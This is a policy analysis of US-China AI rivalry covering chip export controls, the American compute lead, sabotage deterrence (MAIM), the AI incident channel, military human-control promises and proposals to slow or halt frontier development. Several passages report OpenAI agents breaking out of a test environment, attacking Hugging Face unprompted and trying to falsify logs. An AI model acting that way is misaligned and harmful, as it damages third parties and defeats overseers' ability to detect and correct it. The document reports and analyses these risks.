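In an August 2026 report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues for a bigger American lead over China. It mainly worries that AI will take over AI research and improve faster than people can build defences. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and is about 8 months ahead. With a bigger lead, American companies could more easily move chips from automated research to safety and security work, or to serving customers.

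IFP doesn't expect the lead to be enough. Spies could erase it by stealing a model. The compute needed to train a given model may also be falling at least tenfold every year, so China would eventually build the same dangerous systems and face the same risks. IFP therefore wants Washington to use its lead as leverage in talks with Beijing. The two governments would start by writing guidelines for managing very rapid progress and discussing possible verification methods.

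IFP thinks the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. It starts with the present 8 months and adds about 7 from stopping distillation and "several months" from tighter chip controls. The controls would therefore have to add more than 9 months. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 8 months, and each further tenfold increase is worth the same, a hundredfold advantage would add 8 more, for a total of 23 months including the gain from stopping distillation. But the gains may overlap, because IFP also says that chip controls make distillation less useful. The 7 months come from an American industry estimate, and the source for the tenfold advantage had not yet been published.

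### Chips, machines and rented computing

U.S. export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them are supposed to produce this lead by limiting China's compute. According to IFP, the limits on machines have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power. China has reduced the U.S. advantage in usable compute to tenfold by getting chips from abroad. IFP blames licensed sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and computing rented in other countries.

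The licensed sales include Nvidia's H200. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes it as the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence. He says Chinese companies have ordered few because they are trying to build their own chips, though he thinks they are "probably many years behind". They may also have been able to rent better chips. According to IFP, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's more advanced GB300 chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

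On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against such arrangements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold for a licence is 12 million units of processing performance, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that share work count as one. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

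A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking about a data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company, which must report monthly instead. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban.

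Even strict enforcement might not add much to the lead. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If China lost that whole quarter, a tenfold American compute advantage would grow to about 13-fold. At 8 months of lead for each tenfold advantage, that adds one month. The effect on the best Chinese models could be greater if, like Kimi K3, they depend on rented chips that their makers can't buy.

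### Would the United States spend its lead on safety?

The value of an 8-month lead depends on how much the leader slows down and how the follower responds. If American companies stopped completely and China continued at the old American pace, China would catch up in 8 months. If American companies instead slowed to three-quarters of that pace, China would need 32 months, or 16 if it responded by going a quarter faster. In formal models of races, a follower may well race while the leader pauses, although a follower that depends on copying the leader would find it hard to speed up.

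The United States has already used its lead to gain some time for safety. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a large advance in cyber capability, and the American government restricted its deployment. Defenders used the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers had anything as good. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would have a comparable model by the end of the year, which left about four months for further repairs. These precautions delayed a finished model, but IFP wants the option of moving resources away from research on the next one.

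American companies also compete with one another. An 8-month lead over China gives Anthropic no spare time if OpenAI is only two months behind. The companies could use the lead for safety only if they all slowed down together, which the government would probably have to require. IFP thinks the US government may be able to enforce such a rule at home today by threatening legal action, without any new verification technology.

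Nothing suggests that the government would do this if the lead were larger, and the people Qian asked in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. An official who thinks of the lead this way will want to keep it and will see time spent on safety as weakening the country's defences.

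The lead may also matter less than Bessent thinks. RAND argued in July 2026 that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding accidents and recovering from them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends strengthening American defences and the AI industry's resilience instead of trying to win the race or slow it. These measures would be useful whether China is two months behind or twenty, but they would help little if superintelligence could overcome any defence.

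### Leverage or proof of containment

The November restrictions tested whether chip controls would drive China away from talks. Beijing opposed them the next day and threatened countermeasures. Two days later, Xi and Trump had a warm meeting in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

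The controls didn't stop the talks, but there is no sign they won concessions. Bessent said the two presidents agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". China's silence about chips doesn't mean it has accepted the restrictions. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University wasn't surprised by the omission because Beijing was focusing on the broader direction of relations.

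Controls give Washington leverage only if China believes that Washington would relax them in return for concessions. Officials could relax them fairly easily under the November rule by granting more licences. But IFP wants Congress to write restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, which would make them harder to trade away. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to make concessions to end them, and good reason to think that safety talks serve to contain it.

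Offering chips in return for inspections, along the lines Baker and colleagues suggest, would be a better test of leverage. The small number of H200 orders suggests that Washington would have to offer more advanced chips.

### Whether controls hide China's chips

Controls also affect how much American officials can learn about Chinese AI development. Officials could name the chips Moonshot used to train Kimi K3 and the country where the training took place, presumably in part because the chips were American and a foreign business was renting them out. If Moonshot does its next training run on Huawei chips in China, American officials will have much less information. Controls also push some buyers towards smugglers, whose chips are the hardest to count.

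Nvidia has long opposed strict controls. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes its complaint that an earlier set, which the November rule formally rescinds, risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage". Nvidia makes money from chip sales, so its opposition is weak evidence that controls backfire. China's reluctance to buy H200s is better evidence of what would happen without controls. It suggests that Beijing would keep building its own chips even if Washington allowed more sales, so relaxing the controls might not make Chinese computing visible again.

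Limits on chipmaking machines can have the opposite effect. If China could make hardly any AI chips, nearly all AI chips would come from American designers, and the Commerce Department could keep a register of who bought them. IFP proposes both the register and tighter limits on machines. It says the most important gap in the current limits is deep-ultraviolet immersion equipment for printing patterns on chips, which the United States and its allies still don't restrict throughout China.

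The November rule may create useful records as well. Suppliers must check who is using their chips in foreign data centres, and The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres there disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors under a later agreement could compare such records with what China declared, but they would have no similar records for chips made and used in China.

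### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw that the rival was about to gain permanent dominance through superintelligence. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyber attacks, and finally bomb a data centre. If the United States and China both expect this, neither should try to build superintelligence alone.

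The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The nuclear threat was to retaliate, but a state following MAIM would strike first, before its rival finished the system. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It proposes that the two governments tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how the attacks would escalate, and that they adopt verification over time.

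Their main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They think this is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a decisive one, and a plausible way for developers to lose control.

### Finding the project and judging how close it is

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that the two governments probably couldn't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest signs to watch, but they don't reveal a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less computing infrastructure than their American rivals. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national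 cloud service, American analysts could mistake this for a superintelligence project.

A hypothetical example shows how likely a mistaken attack could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that China is close to superintelligence, and that American intelligence would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if China were close and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. After an alarm, the chance that China is close would be about 30 per cent. If Washington thinks Chinese dominance would be five times as bad as the conflict that sabotage would start, it will attack whenever that chance is above 20 per cent. It would therefore attack after every alarm, and about 70 per cent of its attacks would hit a project that wasn't close to superintelligence. Officials who feared superintelligence more would attack on even weaker evidence.

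Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They also think today's projects are easy to watch, because frontier data centres are huge and security at most laboratories is lax. Security seems to be laxer at American laboratories than at Chinese ones, which AI Frontiers describes as much harder to infiltrate. Beijing might therefore have a much clearer view of American progress than Washington has of China's.

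Even good spies might not know when a project had advanced far enough to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI will take over research gradually, so a rival could keep making small advances, none of which seemed enough on its own. IFP observes that each recent generation of models has already taken on more of the research that people used to do. It also cites forecasts from the leaders of AI companies, who expect full automation in 2028, and from the research organisation METR, which expects over 99 per cent automation by 2032.

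Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyber attack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a government that attacks a power grid knows the act is hostile, while an AI company that automates another tenth of its research may think of it as ordinary business.

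David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, governments would need an earlier threshold for responding, and MIRI proposes one based on chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres. This would be much easier to monitor but would also delay useful AI.

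### Disabling the project

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. If somebody corrupts a model's training, developers can restore a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips may be harder to attack because they are spread across many sites and owners. In the war games that MIRI draws on, both sides often sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but did not stop. However, there were few games, and the players were guessing at what the weapons could do.

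Delay may not be enough to deter a state that expects an enormous prize. If it values victory at 20 times the cost of the project, it will go ahead with any chance of success above 5 per cent. Sabotage that cut its chance from 80 to 40 per cent would not change its decision.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) considers MAIM as a strategy for the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its objection that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, which implies that the state might as well try. They reply that the threat would still help, because the state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused to negotiate and kept going, its rivals would at least know what it intended. These benefits are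 smaller than the benefit of preventing superintelligence.

A government could strengthen its threat by extending it to targets other than AI projects, such as other industries or military bases. MIRI thinks MAIM probably wouldn't work without such threats, and that they would make it much more dangerous.

### Avoiding a war

The critics at RAND worry most about escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn of attacks based on poor intelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Mueller also co-wrote the paper that favours resilience over racing, so RAND's criticisms come from a small group. Other specialists have doubts too. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*,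 Lonergan (2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about military AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. Beijing might accept this principle and still deny that its project was a bid for dominance. As long as the two sides disagree about what a project is for, each can believe it is defending itself.

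Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts the whole strategy, partly because states may be unable to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter for deterrence, since the fear of losing a project is the same whoever destroys it. But it matters a great deal after an attack, because a state could retaliate against the wrong country. AI systems make this mistake more likely. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. If they had attacked a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily have thought the American government was responsible.

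Rented computing adds another danger, because the United States might have to attack a data centre in Thailand, an American ally, to stop a project like Kimi K3 by force.

### How the two strategies interfere with each other

Both strategies depend on estimating the rival's progress, and the same mistake causes different harm under each:

| Washington's mistake | If it relies on a lead | If it relies on sabotage |
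|---|---|---|
| Thinks China is closer than it is | Cuts safety work it had time for | Attacks a harmless project |
| Thinks China is further behind than it is | Slows down for too long and loses the lead | Acts too late |

IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to spy on Chinese laboratories, executives and chip companies, much as a government following MAIM would. Spying can raise tensions because, as AI Frontiers notes, an agent watching a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

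But the strategies also conflict. To keep its lead, the United States has to protect its models from theft, and IFP recommends security strong enough to resist foreign governments. Deterrence by sabotage requires each side's project to stay visible and vulnerable, so MAIM's supporters want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways a rival would see as a drastic escalation. MAIM's supporters would also expect China to consider an attack if the United States had a two-year lead protected by strong security. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

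### What each strategy does to a later agreement

A large lead reduces how much verification the United States needs. During a freeze, a hidden Chinese project running at half speed would need 16 months to close an 8-month gap and 48 months to close a two-year one. With a two-year lead, American inspectors could take years to find the project, and the United States might accept an agreement that relied mostly on satellites and declarations. But China would be agreeing to stay two years behind, and would probably want a great deal in return, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of American AI. A lead therefore helps an agreement most if the United States is willing to give some of it up.

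The threat of sabotage could help enforce an agreement by attaching a penalty to violations, which inspections alone can't do. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat could also push reluctant states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

The threat of sabotage also makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected state, since a list of its data centres would show a rival what to attack. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to scatter and hide its chips. The threat is less harmful once the two sides have agreed on what counts as a violation and can check for it, because a state that complies then has less reason to fear an attack.

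## Agreements reached and proposed between the United States and China

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these arrangements lets either country inspect the other. The proposals are more ambitious. Some leaders of AI companies want to slow frontier development, and researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would halt it. The table starts with the arrangements that need the least verification.

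| Arrangement | What a state promises | What it could gain by cheating | How the other side might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | To exchange views | Information about its rival, for nothing in return | Its own questions get no useful answers |
| Incident channel | To warn of serious AI incidents | It avoids embarrassment and protects secrets | It suffers an incident that nobody warned it about |
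| Human control of nuclear weapons | To leave the decision to people | A faster or more certain response to an attack | Almost no way except espionage |
| Human involvement in military operations | To launch no major operation without a person | Faster decisions in battle | Hard to tell, even after an attack |
| Slower frontier development | To slow by an agreed amount | Some months of progress | Tests of released models, monitoring of data centres |
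| MIRI's draft treaty | To train no model above a fixed size | Possibly a decisive lead | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers |

### Talks

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society mainly blames the choice of delegates, who came from the White House and the two foreign ministries and had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them.

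Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue a few days later (South China Morning Post, 2026), but Washington at first issued no matching statement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the first session to shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York that month, and the two sides discussed warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

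Talks need no verification because neither side gives anything up by attending. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep attending, but also a reason not to send their best-informed people.

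In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

Exchanging testing methods would involve the trade-off between transparency and security. Under the executive order of June 2026, American agencies keep their main cyber test secret, because the thresholds could reveal to an adversary what American hackers and defenders can do. Washington is unlikely to share that test with Beijing. Asia Society thinks the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction might be an easier subject, since neither government wants third parties to have such weapons. American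 nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for this danger since April 2024, and China's AI safety framework lists it.

A government gives up little by attending talks, so its attendance is weak evidence of whether it intends to race. An official would have good reason to refuse only if they expected the rival to learn more than it revealed.

### The incident channel

The two governments announced the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical:

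| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing's text kept the usual term. The difference probably won't matter in practice, unless a government argues that an accident with a modest AI system was not a super intelligence incident. A more serious problem is that neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for a warning or names the office that would answer a call.

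Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He could accept the communication channel without changing his mind, because it does not limit what American companies build.

An agreement to warn each other of accidents can work even between governments that distrust each other. A state that promises to train no large models gives something up, so its rival needs to check that it complies, whereas a state that warns of an accident is mostly protecting itself from retaliation for an attack it never ordered. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Neither side inspected the other's weapons to verify compliance.

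Timing determines how believable a warning is. Suppose an American company's AI agent is attacking a Chinese power company, and Beijing initially puts the chance that Washington ordered the attack at 40 per cent. If Washington calls it an accident only after Beijing complains, Beijing learns little, because a guilty government would make the same excuse. If 80 per cent of guilty governments and 95 per cent of innocent ones would call the attack an accident at that point, Beijing's estimate falls only to 36 per cent.

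A warning that arrives before Beijing has noticed anything, with instructions for blocking the agent, is much stronger evidence of an accident because it would ruin a deliberate attack. If 5 per cent of guilty governments and 60 per cent of innocent ones would send such a warning, receiving one would lower Beijing's estimate of the probability of a deliberate attack to 5 per cent. If Beijing expected a warning and none came, its estimate would rise to 61 per cent. An unreliable channel could therefore make an accident look more like an attack.

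A government can't warn of an incident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows how slow discovery can be. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the target had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing in time. The agents had also tried to falsify the logs, so even a prompt report might have contained false information.

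On 3 December, administration officials met six American companies that had signed a White House pledge in September. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report of the White House statement, says that the companies will hire outside auditors by the end of December, set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and publish a plan for controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls might let a company spot a runaway agent sooner, but none of these promises requires the company to tell the government about it.

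Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on which incidents deserve a warning. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but probably so many more that officials might start to ignore them. Under Chan's threshold, a warning might come only after the harm had occurred. The governments could avoid this delay by including incidents that are likely to cause serious harm, but they would then have to trust each other's guesses about what is likely.

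Deliberate attacks are harder to include in the channel. Before the summit, Bessent named both uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as subjects for the channel, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. If Washington warned Beijing about a criminal group in China, Beijing could take the warning as an accusation that it was sheltering the group. A government that had ordered an attack would have no reason to use the channel.

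Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when tension is high, but that its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. To be useful, a warning may have to include how an agent got into a system. If the agent used a previously unknown software flaw, Beijing would learn of the flaw from the warning, and Chinese hackers could use it elsewhere before anyone repaired it. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts to send, such as the target, the time and whether the agent is still running.

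A crisis channel also needs someone to answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. For lesser incidents, Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff.

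The channel is least useful for accidents that stay inside one country. A state has to explain an attack on a foreign power company, but it can hide a model that escaped its developers' control and harmed nobody abroad. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing for more than two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. An escaped AI model might leave nothing for other countries to detect, so rival developers about to make the same mistake might get no warning.

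Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He believes China is behind in AI but close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He still thinks talks can help both sides understand the risks. The two presidents went further in November, but only in promises that neither government has published in detail, so it is not clear that he was wrong.

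### Promises about military decisions

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Neither side can verify the promise, because that would require inspecting the software in its rival's nuclear command system, which states are very unlikely to allow. The promise is credible mainly because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. A leader who feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order a response might be more willing to do so. If Beijing came to believe that AI would let the United States find and destroy China's missiles in a single strike, it would have more reason to automate its response.

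Trump and Xi discussed a wider promise in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the summit includes the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems.

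Bessent left the scope of the promise unclear. The Straits Times quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. Under the first wording, the promise would cover even a drone's choice of a single target, but under the second, a commander could approve an operation and leave every later decision to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

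The temptation to cheat is also stronger than with nuclear weapons, because an army that decides faster can win a battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can make decisions faster than their opponents. He supports the principle but thinks it needs defined limits, since commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who has to approve 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each. A person would be involved in every decision, but an investigator reading the records afterwards might see little difference from a fully automatic system.

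An official who expects the rival to let machines decide whenever that is faster will see the promise to require human approval as a handicap for his own side. If written rules specified which decisions need approval and how much time an officer must have for them, officials could compare those rules with a rival's training and equipment, but they still couldn't tell what happened in a secret operation.

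According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump also said at the White House on 20 November that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. A day earlier, in Shenzhen, he had attacked "globalist" regulation. The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain between two leaders. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Chinese promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The presidents' next chance to put an agreement in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in December.

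### Proposals to slow the pace

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A person could sign the letter without wanting a slowdown now, because it doesn't set a date for using the tools.

Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so would gain from such a programme, lists three claims that the tools might let a developer prove:

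- Certain chips only run existing models and do not train new ones.
- The model running on certain chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.
- A training run uses the code and data that the parties agreed on.

The first claim would not be enough to slow automated research, because an AI system that designs its successor does much of its work by writing and testing programs, which counts as inference. A data centre's operator could therefore prove that it had trained no models there while thousands of copies of a model worked on the next one. The second claim would help more, since the parties could approve only models too weak to do such research well. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can prove only one.

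A critic could object that governments will find it harder to refuse limits once the tools exist. That is an advantage for people who want limits, and others may still prefer to have the option, as IFP does.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further and proposes three steps, which the news agency ANI summarises as outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. American law and evaluators could enforce the first two steps without Chinese help. The third would need verification that both countries trust.

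The essay limits an American slowdown to the size of the American lead. China could not cheat on this part of the plan, because it would have promised nothing, but the United States could overestimate its lead. Suppose Washington believes it is 8 months ahead and has its companies stop for 6 months, while China advances at the pace the American companies kept before stopping. The United States would end the pause 2 months ahead if its estimate was right, but 2 months behind if its real lead was 4 months.

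Qian objects that the plan gives Washington no point at which to start slowing. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", but Qian sees how large is enough as more a psychological question than a technical one, because people who are anxious about losing to China will keep finding reasons to think the lead is too small. "Get ahead first" could then be used indefinitely to argue against any limit on speed.

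Congress could set the threshold in advance by requiring American companies to devote a fixed share of their computing to safety whenever CAISI measured a Chinese lag of more than six months. This would leave less room for shifting standards, although officials could still dispute CAISI's tests and companies could press for a higher threshold.

Amodei's limit partly addresses Trump's fear that China would use a slowdown to overtake the United States. But the plan offers China very little. It would keep chip restrictions in place, and global cooperation might mean that China accepts second place in exchange for a safer race.

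### MIRI's draft treaty

A halt would require far more verification than anything the two governments have discussed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, while keeping existing AI applications available. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Because the two countries would not trust each other's word, the draft also supports each country's own efforts to check compliance.

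The treaty would limit the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, which Chinese developers released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the upper limit.

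If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster would reach the two limits in these times:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

The top row helps explain why the draft would monitor even clusters of about 16 chips. The site in the third row, with cooling equipment like a hotel's, could break the main limit within a month. But the violator would gain little, because the resulting model would be trained with less computation than models anyone could download in 2025. A violation would matter more if it led to a dangerous system. If training one took 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, a thousand chips would need 79 years, and a violator would have to hide about 100,000 chips to finish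 within 10 months. The low limit therefore gives inspectors a wide margin for missing small sites.

Better algorithms would reduce that margin. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, developers could do in under seven years with 10^24 FLOP what now takes 10^27. If it falls tenfold every year, which IFP thinks is possible, they would need only three years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Research on new ways to train a model across widely scattered computers, for example, might undermine verification.

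The research ban is the hardest part to check because a mathematician can improve an algorithm on paper, without using chips that inspectors could count. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to find forbidden work, so governments would have to question scientists about their ideas. A state that wanted to cheat might well start with banned research, since a small team could make useful progress without many chips and save the results until the treaty collapsed.

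Members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. They would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the coalition. They could impose sanctions and visa bans on those countries, and would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if necessary. That could mean sabotage, as under MAIM, but the members would first agree on what counts as a violation.

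Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up some useful AI, end the American technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose losses on industry and financial markets. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race towards superintelligence carries greater risks. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far above the risk that governments tolerate from nuclear power stations.

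An official who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent would reach a different answer. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI, so governments might support one even if they did not fear a loss of control. This reply is weaker than their main argument, since a government worried about unemployment has less drastic remedies than stopping AI research. The treaty probably depends on both Washington and Beijing taking the risk of catastrophe very seriously.

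Other countries could also undermine a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps two years if China paused too. They expect the two powers to use pressure and incentives to get nearly every other country to join. That seems plausible while few countries make advanced chips, but less plausible once more do. They acknowledge that new capabilities or training methods could make their plan less effective.

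They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. A few influential people have since moved towards supporting one. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than they are. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Neither Wang nor Ansari speaks for the American government.

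### Designs for rivals that distrust each other

Governments that would reject MIRI's treaty today might accept a weaker version that limits what they lose if the other side cheats. Four designs could do this, but each would be unacceptable to a government that holds certain beliefs about its rival.

| Design | How it limits the loss | Belief about the rival that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Small, reversible steps | Each side risks little before it checks the other | It could gain a decisive lead within one step |
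| Reciprocal pauses | A pause ends unless the other side joins it | It will use any pause to catch up |
| Exit clauses | A state can leave if it feels threatened | It is secretly preparing to leave first |
| Limits triggered by events | The limits stay off until a defined event | It would hide the event |

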